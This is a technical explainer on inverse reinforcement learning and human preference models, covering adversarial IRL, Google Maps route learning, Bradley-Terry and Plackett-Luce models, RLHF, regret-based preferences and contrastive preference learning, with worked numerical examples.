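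The researchers tested guided cost learning on a real robot, using 25 to 30 demonstrations per task that people gave by moving the robot's arm. One task was to place a plate gently in a rack. A hand-written reward made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. Guided cost learning succeeded every time on this task, while relative-entropy IRL, which does not adapt its samples, never did.

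The second task, pouring almonds into a cup, gave a more mixed result. The controller succeeded 84.7% of the time at new cup positions if reward learning continued at those positions. When the researchers kept the learned reward fixed and trained a new controller with it, success fell to 34%. Finn and colleagues concluded that for complex skills the learned rewards tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggested keeping the controller and discarding the reward. That works for imitation, but it doesn't reveal what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

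### Training a discriminator

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the estimation of Z into a classification problem. They borrowed the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces examples and a *discriminator* learns to tell them from real ones. Here the generator is a policy π and the real examples are the demonstrator's steps. The discriminator's probability that a step came from the demonstrator has a fixed form,

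D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)),

where f is a function to be learned. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). Maximising its expected sum means maximising return under f plus causal entropy, as in the causal model.

Suppose a driver leaving home turns left two-thirds of the time and the policy turns left half the time. The best discriminator has exp(f) = 2/3 for the left turn and 1/3 for the right, so the policy's reward is log(4/3) = 0.29 for turning left and log(2/3) = −0.41 for turning right. The policy therefore learns to turn left more often, and both rewards reach zero when it does so two-thirds of the time. The method never has to calculate Z, because π(a|s) already adds up to 1 and comparing f with it fixes the scale of exp(f).

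Once the policy matches the demonstrator, D is one half everywhere and f(s, a) = log π(a|s), the soft advantage, which mixes an action's reward with what it makes possible. Fu and colleagues separated the two by writing

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

and putting this f into the discriminator. If the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected, then g is the true reward and h the soft value, each up to a constant.

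The separation helped when circumstances changed. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the learned reward made the robot turn round and crawl with its back legs, scoring 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316. A policy from a related method that imitates behaviour without recovering a reward scored −59 and did not move the robot forward.

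However, making the reward depend only on the state can lower performance. On a standard running task where conditions stayed the same, the state-only version scored 892, against 1,840 for an unrestricted one. Fu and colleagues also tried a discriminator for whole trajectories, which Finn and others had proposed. It overfitted easily and failed on all but the simplest of four tasks.

Gleave and Toyer warn that many implementations of these methods treat the reward as zero once an episode ends, while the design of the network can force it to be positive until then. In a simulated hopping task, a constant positive reward until the robot falls is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour. A good score on that task may therefore show only that the robot learned to stay upright, so they recommend comparing methods on episodes of fixed length.

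### Google Maps

These substitutes are unnecessary for road networks, because their states and transitions are known. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) therefore used planning algorithms and scaled them to 200 million states. They trained a separate model for each region, merged road segments where the driver has no choice, and used 1.4 years of GPU time. Among the 110 million training trips, car trips averaged 9.7 km and about a hundred road segments.

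A reward suits this problem better than a policy because each destination needs a different policy. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that the system computes each segment's reward once, stores it, and answers requests with a fast search for the route with the highest return. The system uses the softmax only in training.

Nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters are adjustments to individual road segments, and many of them correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map treated one road as private because of a gate, but the gate is almost never closed and drivers regularly went through. The model learned a large positive adjustment for that segment, so its routes no longer detoured around the road.

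The training method, *receding horizon inverse planning*, combines three methods described above. It computes soft values for the first H steps from the demonstrated route and assumes that the driver takes the single best route after that. It is the same as maximum-margin planning when H = 0, the step-by-step rule when H = 1, and the maximum-entropy trajectory model when H has no limit. Barnes and colleagues got the best routes with H = 10, which also trained 70% faster than the trajectory model. They suggest that people may plan this way too, weighing many options nearby and approximating the rest.

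The table shows how often drivers in nine metropolitan areas took exactly the predicted route. Predicting the fastest route was right for 40.3% of car trips, and Google's earlier system, which added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns, was right for 42.7%.

| Method | Linear reward | One parameter per segment | Neural network plus one parameter per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin planning | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
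| Step-by-step rule | 45.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon | 45.5% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

Among the three probabilistic methods, the choice of reward function matters far more than the choice of method. Moving from a linear reward to the richest one adds almost five percentage points, while the methods differ by less than half a point in any column. The trajectory model's advantage in Pittsburgh did not carry over, and on scooters and other two-wheelers the step-by-step rule beat it by 55.5% to 54.9%.

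The headline improvement of 16 to 24% is a relative gain in exact matches over Google's earlier system. The share of matching car trips worldwide rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers, the share rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a gain of 24.1%, but this covers only the nine metropolitan areas because worldwide data were not available.

An exact match shows that the system predicted the driver's route, but that route isn't necessarily a better one. The trips also come from people who had navigation switched on, so many were probably following a route Google had suggested. That should favour the earlier system, which makes the gain more impressive, but some of the learned "preferences" may be a willingness to follow instructions. Barnes reports improvements in live experiments with users but gives no figures.

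Barnes and colleagues also ran into loops that make Z infinite. When rewards came close to zero, training with the trajectory model became unstable. They proved that Z is finite when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exponentiated rewards, excluding the destination, is below 1. In the earlier example with two loops, this condition gives the same threshold of log 2 per circuit. Any finite H avoids the problem.

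### Payment fraud

*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies IRL to data from the payment company Ant International to learn how fraudsters behave. The goal was to generate realistic fraud for training detectors. Each action is a payment, with a card, a device, an amount and a waiting time, and the state is the history of earlier payments and whether they went through.

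He and colleagues chose a linear reward so that analysts could interpret its weights. One feature, for example, records whether someone switches cards but keeps the same device after the system rejects a payment as risky. They fitted the weights by matching the average features of real and generated fraud, and improved the policy after each update. They report that detectors trained with the generated sequences did better than those trained with data from rival methods, and that tests in the live payment system confirmed the benefit.

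Better detectors are evidence that the generated sequences are useful, but they don't show that the weights are the fraudsters' real preferences. There are too many possible payments to list, so at each step the policy chooses from a limited set of candidates, some based on past fraud and others assembled at random. If many of the candidates are card switches, the policy will switch cards often without any reward for doing so, and the fitted weight on switching will be lower than it would be with fewer such candidates.

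## How does the same formula arise for pairwise preferences?

The weights fitted to the fraud data depended on which payments were among the candidates. Comparing two trajectories avoids this problem because the choice set is known and contains only those two. The partition function therefore has only two terms.

### From all trajectories to two

In the maximum-entropy trajectory model, a trajectory τ has probability exp(R(τ))/Z. Suppose we know that the driver took either τ₁ or τ₂, with returns R₁ and R₂, but we don't know which. The probability that it was τ₁ is

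p(τ₁) / (p(τ₁) + p(τ₂)) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

because every term contains the same factor 1/Z, which cancels. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R₁) gives

1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)) = σ(R₁ − R₂).

This formula is the Bradley-Terry model. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies the same algebra to any score assigned to a trajectory, so the logistic form does not depend on the score being a sum of rewards.

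In the three-route example, where each kilometre has a reward of −0.834, the full model gives the 1 km route a probability of 0.616 and the 2 km route 0.268. The shorter route's share of their combined probability is 0.616/(0.616 + 0.268), or 69.7%. The Bradley-Terry model gives σ(0.834), which is also 69.7%.

The share computed from 0.616 and 0.268 applies to a driver who had three routes to choose from, on the days they took one of the two shorter ones. The logistic formula applies to a person who has only two options, or who sees two routes on a screen and says which is better. The two answers agree under two assumptions that the algebra does not prove: the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available (Luce's axiom), and people judge trips by the same rule they use when driving.

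We can also go from comparisons back to the trajectory model. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that comparisons between trajectories follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a score that includes an entropy bonus. It then looks for the distribution over trajectories whose log-probabilities best predict those comparisons. A softmax over trajectories predicts every pair perfectly, because the difference in log-probability between any two trajectories matches the difference in their scores. For example, if people prefer each of the three routes to the next longest with odds of 2.30 to 1, the probabilities have to be 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. Direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models, uses a similar step.

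### The two likelihoods

For both kinds of data, the log-likelihood is the return of the chosen option minus a log-sum-exp over the choice set. In the table, the reward is linear and p stands for σ(R₁ − R₂).

| | Demonstration of τ | Judgement that τ₁ is better than τ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Choice set | Every trajectory from the same start | τ₁ and τ₂ |
| Log-likelihood | R(τ) − log Σ exp(R(τ′)) | R₁ − log(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) |
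| Gradient | φ(τ) − E_θ[φ] | φ(τ₁) − [p φ(τ₁) + (1 − p) φ(τ₂)] |

Each gradient is the chosen option's features minus the features the model expected. For a comparison, it simplifies to

(1 − p) × (φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂)).

The factor 1 − p is the model's probability for the opposite answer, so a less probable answer changes the weights more. With a weight of −0.834 per kilometre, an answer for the 1 km route over the 2 km route has a gradient of 0.303 × (1 − 2) = −0.303, which makes the weight more negative. An answer for the 2 km route has a gradient of +0.697. If people give the first answer 69.7% of the time, the weight does not change on average. A demonstration of the 1 km route has a gradient of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, because the average length under the model is 1.5 km.

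Fitting a linear reward to comparisons is ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features. It needs no backward pass, samples or model of what each action does, and loops in the road network can't make the sum infinite.

The amount of information an observation gives about the weight depends on how much the options differ. With plenty of data, the precision of the estimate is proportional to the variance of the feature over the choice set, under the model's probabilities. In the example, this variance is 0.48 for a demonstration, 0.21 for a comparison of the 1 km and 2 km routes, and 0.53 for a comparison of the 1 km and 3 km routes. A demonstration therefore gives more information than two comparisons of the 1 km and 2 km routes, but slightly less than one comparison of the 1 km and 3 km routes.

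Jeon and colleagues tested demonstrations against comparisons in simulated grid worlds. The reward had three weights, and the algorithm chose each question to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. Demonstrations were more useful at the start, when almost nothing was known about the reward, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning. The simulated person never made mistakes, so the experiment did not test how the two compare when answers are noisy.

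### Rankings

The *Plackett-Luce model* extends the softmax to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three options ranked 1, 2, 3, the probability is

exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) + exp(R₃)) × exp(R₂)/(exp(R₂) + exp(R₃)).

At −0.834 per kilometre, the chance of ranking the three routes from shortest to longest is 0.616 × 0.697, or 43%. With two options, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

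The probability of a ranking depends on whether people build it from the best option down or from the worst option up. Suppose people instead pick the worst option first, with probabilities proportional to exp(−R), and then the worst of the rest. Every comparison of two routes has the same probability as before, but the chance of the order 1 km, 3 km, 2 km rises from 19% to 23%. The model is therefore a claim about how people construct a ranking as well as about their rewards.

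*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses the Plackett-Luce model to connect *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) with maximum-entropy IRL. RLHF fits a reward to people's judgements and then trains a policy on that reward. The researcher supplies the options, and the person compares or ranks them. In maximum-entropy IRL, the options are all the trajectories from the starting state, and the observer learns only which one was ranked first. Both methods maximise the likelihood of the same choice model, but with different choice sets. The paper assumes deterministic transitions for this result.

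They also suggest splitting a demonstration into pairs. A driver who takes the 1 km route has in effect preferred it to the 2 km and 3 km routes. If the softmax model is right, the driver's choices between any two routes have Bradley-Terry odds, so fitting the pairs gives the correct weights with enough data. But the pairs come from a single decision, so a calculation that treats them as independent will overstate how much we know.

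Splitting a ranking into pairs has a similar drawback. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimates still converge on the true weights, but that using the likelihood of the whole ranking gives more precise estimates when there is a lot of data. In their simulations, the gap was larger with nine options than with four.

Some researchers construct preference pairs without anyone having chosen between the two options. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) presents methods that learn from records of students and hospital patients. One of these methods uses a Bradley-Terry objective to contrast good trajectories with observed failures, and it predicted decisions better than earlier methods on three clinical datasets and one from education.

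What such a score means depends on where the failures come from. If we pair random successes with random failures, the score that fits best is

log(frequency among successes / frequency among failures),

plus a constant. This equals the return only if the successes are a softmax that takes the failures' distribution as its base. If doctors reserve a treatment for the sickest patients, it could be common among the failures, and so get a low score, even when it was the right treatment.

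### Bradley-Terry from maximum entropy

We can also derive the Bradley-Terry model from maximum entropy without starting from trajectories. Hamilton and colleagues trace this derivation to Henery in 1986 and a more complete version to Joe in 1988.

Suppose people have compared several routes in pairs. Let mᵢⱼ be the number of comparisons between routes i and j, wᵢ the number of comparisons that route i won, and pᵢⱼ the probability that i beats j. We choose the probabilities with the greatest total entropy, subject to the condition that each route's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

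Σ mᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ = wᵢ for every route i, where the sum runs over its opponents j.

Let λᵢ be the multiplier for route i's wins. (These λs have nothing to do with the KL coefficient used in training language models.) Raising pᵢⱼ adds to the expected wins of i and takes the same amount from j, so setting the derivative to zero gives

−log(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)) + λᵢ − λⱼ = 0,

and therefore pᵢⱼ = σ(λᵢ − λⱼ). The multipliers are the routes' strengths in the Bradley-Terry model, just as the multipliers on features became reward weights in the trajectory model.

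Suppose people compare each pair of the three routes 100 times, and the 1 km, 2 km and 3 km routes win 154, 100 and 46 comparisons. Many sets of probabilities match these totals, including the following two.

| | 1 km beats 2 km | 2 km beats 3 km | 1 km beats 3 km | Entropy per set of three comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.66 |
| An alternative | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.57 |

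In the alternative, the 1 km route is more likely to beat the 2 km route than to beat the 3 km route. In the maximum-entropy solution, the odds multiply as Good required, with 2.3 to 1 for each of the first two comparisons and 5.3 to 1 for the third. This follows from maximizing the entropy, which stops rising at exactly the point where the odds multiply.

Hamilton and colleagues describe another result, by Bühlmann and Huber in 1963, that leads to the same formula. It assumes that each route's total wins contain all the information in the data about its strength. Reversing three results that form a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, leaves every route's total unchanged, so the likelihood ratio between any two sets of strengths must also stay the same. This is only possible if the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating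 C.

Matching wins has the same weaknesses as matching average features. With only a few comparisons, the results may depend heavily on luck, and a route that wins every comparison gets infinite strength.

*To stay discovered* (Aldous and Kolesnik, 2018) shows that, apart from such extreme cases, every possible set of expected wins has a Bradley-Terry model that matches it. It also shows that if we replace entropy with another suitable function, the same argument produces a model based on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, instead of the logistic function. This model can match the wins just as well. The exponential therefore comes from the choice of entropy, as it does in forecasting.

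If we know each route's features, we can match the winners' features instead of each route's number of wins. A route with features φ then has strength θ · φ. Setting the gradient of the comparison log-likelihood to zero gives the same matching condition, so maximum entropy and maximum likelihood give the same result here too.

### Corrections, off switches and other evidence

Jeon and colleagues extend the softmax to many other kinds of human behaviour, under the name *reward-rational choice*. To interpret a piece of behaviour, we specify the set of options the person had and a *grounding*, which translates each option into a trajectory or a distribution over trajectories. The probability of choosing option c is then proportional to

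exp(β × the expected return of the trajectories that c stands for).

| Behaviour | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two trajectories | The two trajectories | Each stands for itself |
| Demonstrating | Every possible trajectory | Each stands for itself |
| Pushing a robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned trajectory, smoothly bent to fit the push |
| Switching a robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Staying still from then on, or carrying on as planned |
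| Giving an instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | All trajectories that obey the instruction, with equal probability |

Suppose a delivery robot's return from staying still is −5. We think the return from its current plan is either −3 or −10, with equal probability. With β = 1, a person would switch the robot off 12% of the time if the plan is worth −3 and 99% of the time if it is worth −10. If the person switches it off, the probability that the plan was worth −10 rises from 50% to 89%. Pressing the switch is mathematically a comparison between two trajectories, even though nobody asked the person to compare them.

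An instruction also conveys information through the other instructions the person could have given. A robot that never moves obeys "do not go into the water", but Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so.

The scheme is less uniform than the table suggests, because Jeon and colleagues had to modify some earlier methods slightly to fit it, including those that learn from the off switch and from rewards and punishments. The choice set is also usually a guess. For example, if the person did not notice the robot or could not reach the off switch, doing nothing was not a choice in the robot's favour.

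### How the formula reached reward learning

The Bradley-Terry model is much older than IRL. Hamilton and colleagues credit it to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the formula to deep reinforcement learning. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which was better. A neural network predicted a reward for each step, and the logistic function turned the difference between the two clips' totals into the probability that a person would prefer one over the other. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the predicted reward and produced new clips to compare.

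With 700 comparisons per task, this method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Human answers were as efficient as answers computed from the true reward on some tasks and as little as half as efficient on others. On one task they did better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that stayed upright. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, the results were more mixed. The agent matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Qbert it never got past the first level.

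The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, which would be hard to demonstrate. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

Comparisons provide little information about behaviour that nobody has seen. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Collecting comparisons throughout training lets people judge such behaviour once it appears.

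Christiano and colleagues did not use the pure Bradley-Terry formula. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the probability of preferring the first clip is

0.9 × σ(R₁ − R₂) + 0.05.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" modifies the softmax model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, on the grounds that people have a constant chance of making an error, however large the difference between the clips. Under the unmodified model, a person picks a clip whose total reward is lower by 8 about once in 3,000 comparisons. Under the modified model, this happens about once in 20, so a single careless answer has hardly any effect on the fitted rewards. The modified formula is no longer a trajectory softmax restricted to two options.

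The paper credits its formula to Bradley and Terry and to the choice rule of Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard, rather than deriving it from maximum-entropy IRL. It compares the predicted rewards to Elo ratings in chess. It cites Ng and Russell for inverse reinforcement learning and mentions guided cost learning as an example of reward learning at scale, but does not cite Ziebart's work. It presents IRL as an alternative for tasks that people can demonstrate.

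In robotics, the two approaches were closer. According to Jeon and colleagues, Holladay and others had applied a softmax model to comparisons in 2016, a year before Christiano and colleagues' paper. Jeon and colleagues put demonstrations and comparisons into one formula in 2020, and Zhu and colleagues connected the two estimation problems in 2023. The formula therefore seems to have reached the two fields separately, from statistical physics and from the study of choice, and researchers worked out the connection later. The two approaches still often appear as separate topics, as in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025).

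### When the link is exact

Deterministic dynamics were essential to the cancellation at the start of this section. In a random environment, the 2008 formula also multiplies by the probability of the chance events, which *X-MEN* (2022) writes as D(τ) and *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats as a base distribution. Z still cancels when we compare two trajectories, but D does not, and the log-odds become

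R₁ − R₂ + log D(τ₁) − log D(τ₂).

The preference model leaves out the last two terms. In the causal model, which handles chance correctly, we must also subtract each trajectory's luck from its return.

The valley road has a sure return of 1, and the mountain road has a return of 3 on a clear day. The pass is clear half the time. The table gives the probability of the mountain trip when we consider only two trajectories, the valley trip and the clear-day mountain trip.

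| Model | Probability of the mountain trip |
|---|---|
| Preference model | 88% |
| Trajectory formula from 2008 | 79% |
| Causal model of a driver | 16% |

The preference model can leave out the transition terms because a person comparing two finished trips can reasonably prefer the clear mountain pass, however unlikely it was. A driver who has to choose a road before knowing the weather will take the mountain road less often. Treating the first person's judgements as if they were the driver's decisions would be a mistake.

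The link holds exactly, even when transitions are random, if we compare actions in the same state instead of finished trajectories. In the causal model, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their soft Q-values. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes IRL as a Bradley-Terry problem within each state, with the extra requirement that the soft Q-values come from a single reward function. But the link applies only if the people answering judge each action by its soft Q-value. If we ask people who judge this way which road is better before departure, they will choose the mountain road 27% of the time, the same as the driver in the causal model.

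The demonstrator and the judge may also differ in their rationality coefficients. Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate β for each piece of feedback. Suppose a driver's trips imply a cost of 0.834 per kilometre, but the same person is twice as consistent when comparing routes on a screen. They will then prefer the 1 km route to the 2 km route 84% of the time, instead of the 69.7% implied by their trips. If we fit both sets of data with a single β, the estimated cost will fall between the values that fit each set separately and will predict neither correctly.

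With both kinds of data, we can estimate how much more consistent the person is in one setting than in the other. We can also test whether the same reward explains both. A different β multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the ratio between any two weights should be the same in both sets of data. If a person's driving implies that avoiding a toll is worth an extra 2 km and their answers imply 5 km, no choice of β can reconcile them.

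Such a disagreement could simply mean that people were asked about something else. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), annotators compare pairs of trajectories for an autonomous vehicle and say which is more ethically appropriate. The model sums the predicted rewards over each trajectory and applies the same logistic formula. The reward now represents an ethical standard, whereas the annotators' own driving might also reflect haste or comfort.

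Finally, the reduction applies to complete trajectories that begin in the same state. A demonstrator never chooses between trajectories that start in different states. Christiano and colleagues, however, showed people short clips that generally began in different states, and they acknowledged that this makes the answers harder to interpret.

Cutting a trajectory short changes the formula even when the starting state is the same. With deterministic dynamics, the probability that a demonstrator begins with a particular segment depends on its reward plus the soft value of the state where it ends. For two segments from the same start, the log-odds are

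R₁ − R₂ + V(end of segment 1) − V(end of segment 2).

The formula for clips depends only on R₁ − R₂. In the network with three equally good routes, turning left and turning right both have a reward of zero, so the clip formula predicts that people will prefer each turn half the time. The trajectory model predicts that demonstrators will turn left two-thirds of the time. The two predictions agree only if the person judging the clips also counts what could happen after the clips end.

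## Do people compare rewards collected or decisions made?

The formula for clips leaves out what might happen after a clip ends. Suppose a driver is 3 km from work on a long straight road, and each kilometre driven has a reward of −1. In one clip the driver covers 2 km towards work, and in another 2 km away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the formula predicts that people will prefer each one half the time, though most people would surely choose the first.

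The softmax turns scores into probabilities, but we still have to choose how to score a segment. The usual score is the sum of the rewards in the segment, which many papers call the *partial return*. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Bradley Knox and colleagues instead proposed *regret*, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available.

### Regret

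Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return available from state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a and then acting optimally. These are ordinary optimal values, without the entropy that soft values include. The regret of a segment is

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)], where the sum runs over its steps.

Each term is zero if the action was optimal and positive otherwise. In the model, people prefer segment 1 with probability σ(regret₂ − regret₁), so they are more likely to prefer the segment with lower regret.

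With deterministic transitions, Q\*(s, a) is the reward for the step plus V\* of the next state. The values of the intermediate states then cancel, leaving

regret = V\*(start) − [R + V\*(end)],

where R is the summed reward. The best possible return from 3 km away is −3. The driver who heads towards work collects −2 and has 1 km left, so the regret is −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0. The driver who heads away collects −2 and has 5 km left, so the regret is −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

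The two models coincide when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. V\*(start) then cancels and V\*(end) is zero, so only the summed rewards matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this when it simulates human answers with summed reward. It does so only for whole trajectories, because answers simulated this way would not resemble human judgements of short segments. However, a judgement of a whole trajectory gives less information about which step was good.

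When outcomes depend on chance, the two models can make different predictions even about whole trajectories. As we saw, someone who compares summed rewards will prefer a mountain trip in clear weather to the valley trip 88% of the time. Under the regret model, they will prefer it only 27% of the time, because choosing the mountain road lowers expected return by 1 whatever the weather turns out to be. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win is a more extreme example of a bad decision with a good result.

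### The delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, using a game in which a van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either ends the trip. Each move costs 1 on plain road and 2 on brick, with 1 off for a coin and 1 extra for a roadblock. Participants learned these values as sums of money and practised driving the van. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. The researchers removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

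On withheld answers, the average log loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. The summed-reward model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. Neither predicts a single answer well, but over 1,812 answers the difference makes the data more than e⁷⁰ times as probable under the regret model. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favour the segment that left the van better placed.

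The researchers then used each model to learn a reward from the answers and computed the best policy for that reward. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model's policies were almost always slightly better. With between 18 and 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The comparison favored the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of answers only to help it. Without that batch, its policies did worse than random driving.

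### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods based on summed reward have worked so well if people answer by regret. Both models add up a score for each step and put the difference between the totals into the logistic function. Under the regret model, the score for a step is the optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). An algorithm that assumes summed reward will therefore learn the advantage and treat it as a reward.

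On the straight road, a kilometre towards work has an advantage of 0. A kilometre away has an advantage of −2, because it earns a reward of −1 and adds a kilometre to the distance left, which lowers future reward by another 1. An agent given these advantages as its reward still drives to work. In general, the best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so an agent can behave optimally by taking the action with the highest immediate reward. In simulations, agents learned faster from this reward than from the true one. Marklund and Van Roy note that the rewards Christiano and colleagues learned from human comparisons also seemed to include anticipated future reward.

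Comparisons between segments of equal length don't change if we add a constant to the score for every step, so the learned scores can all be too high or too low. Suppose they are too high by 1.5. If a kilometre towards work then scores 1.5 and a kilometre away scores −0.5, the agent gains 1 each time it drives away and back, and it never arrives. If the scores are too low, an agent may end a task it should continue.

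One remedy is to extend the training segments past the end of the task with steps whose reward is fixed at zero. This brings the highest score in each state closer to zero, but not to zero. Another is to skip the planning stage and always take the action with the highest learned advantage, since adding the same constant to every action doesn't change which is highest. In 1,080 simulated runs, this second method and the mistaken one performed differently in 75. In 73 of those, Knox and colleagues could predict which would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total and whether the optimal policy ends the task.

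They interpret the training of chatbots in the same way. Developers usually treat each reply as a complete task, although a conversation has many turns. This simplification does no harm if people already judge a reply partly by where it leads the conversation.

### Learning a policy without a reward model

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, went further and removed the reward model altogether. Their derivation has three steps.

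1. Score each segment by its summed advantage, so that the probability of preferring segment 1 is σ(Σ A\*(segment 1) − Σ A\*(segment 2)).
2. Use the softmax version of the advantage, which equals α log π\*(a|s), where π\* is the best policy when entropy has a weight of α.
3. Replace π\* with a policy π that we can train, and choose the π that makes people's answers most probable.

The probability of preferring segment 1 becomes

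σ(α Σ log π(a|s) − α Σ log π(a|s)),

where the first sum runs over segment 1 and the second over segment 2. If rewards are discounted, each term is multiplied by γ^t. Training raises the probability of the actions in the preferred segment relative to those in the other. It requires no reward model, no planning and no further attempts at the task.

Suppose people prefer driving 2 km towards work to driving 2 km away from it with odds of 27 to 1. Let α = 1, and let p be the policy's probability of heading towards work at each kilometre. The best fit satisfies 2 log(p/(1 − p)) = log 27, so p = 0.84. This is the softmax policy for a driver on a long straight road whose reward is −1 per kilometre, and we found it without estimating that reward. A constant can't cause trouble here, because adding one to the log-probability of every action would stop the probabilities from adding up to 1.

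The second step changes the preference model slightly. In the network with three equally good routes, both first turns have zero regret. Knox's model therefore gives them equal probabilities of being preferred, while the softmax version with α = 1 gives the left turn twice the probability of the other. The difference between the models shrinks as α approaches zero.

Hejna and colleagues proved that the method recovers the optimal policy for the judge's reward, where "optimal" includes the entropy term. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, answers that follow the softmax advantage model, a policy flexible enough to fit them, and a known discount factor. With limited data, many policies can fit equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged. The researchers therefore reduced the weight on the rejected segment, which favours policies that stay close to the data. They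 also proved that the learned policy is always optimal for *some* reward. This is a weak guarantee, because any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal in this sense for the reward α log π(a|s).

The method was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with segments of 64 steps. With one comparison for every two segments, it beat earlier methods on five tasks when the policy received the positions of the arm and objects. When the policy received images, it performed about as well as a leading method that learns a reward first. It trained in 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters, while the reward-learning method took 16.5 hours and used 9.6 million. However, a program generated all the answers from estimated regret, so these tests measure how well the method works when its assumption about people is roughly true.

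Results with real human answers were mixed. The table gives scores on four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, with 100 or 500 human comparisons each. Both alternatives learn a reward first.

| Dataset | Contrastive preference learning | Standard reward model | Transformer reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert data | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Walker, replay data | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
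| Hopper, medium and expert data | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Hopper, replay data | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

Hejna and colleagues suggest that the result on the second dataset was poor because one person had labelled it by following rules planned in advance, and those rules may not have resembled regret.

### What the judge expects to happen next

The regret model assumes the judge knows the best course of action. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider this unrealistic, since one reason for building AI systems is to make decisions people find difficult. They score a segment by its *bootstrapped return*, the sum of its rewards plus the judge's own estimate of the reward still to come. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same score but with the optimal value V\* as the estimate.

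Suppose one driver starts 10 km from work and drives 2 km towards it, while another starts 3 km away and drives 2 km in the wrong direction. If the judge correctly estimates how far each driver still has to go, the three scores give very different predictions.

| Score | Probability of preferring the first driver's clip |
|---|---|
| Summed reward | 50% |
| Regret | 98% |
| Bootstrapped return | 5% |

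The first driver made better decisions, but the second is still closer to work.

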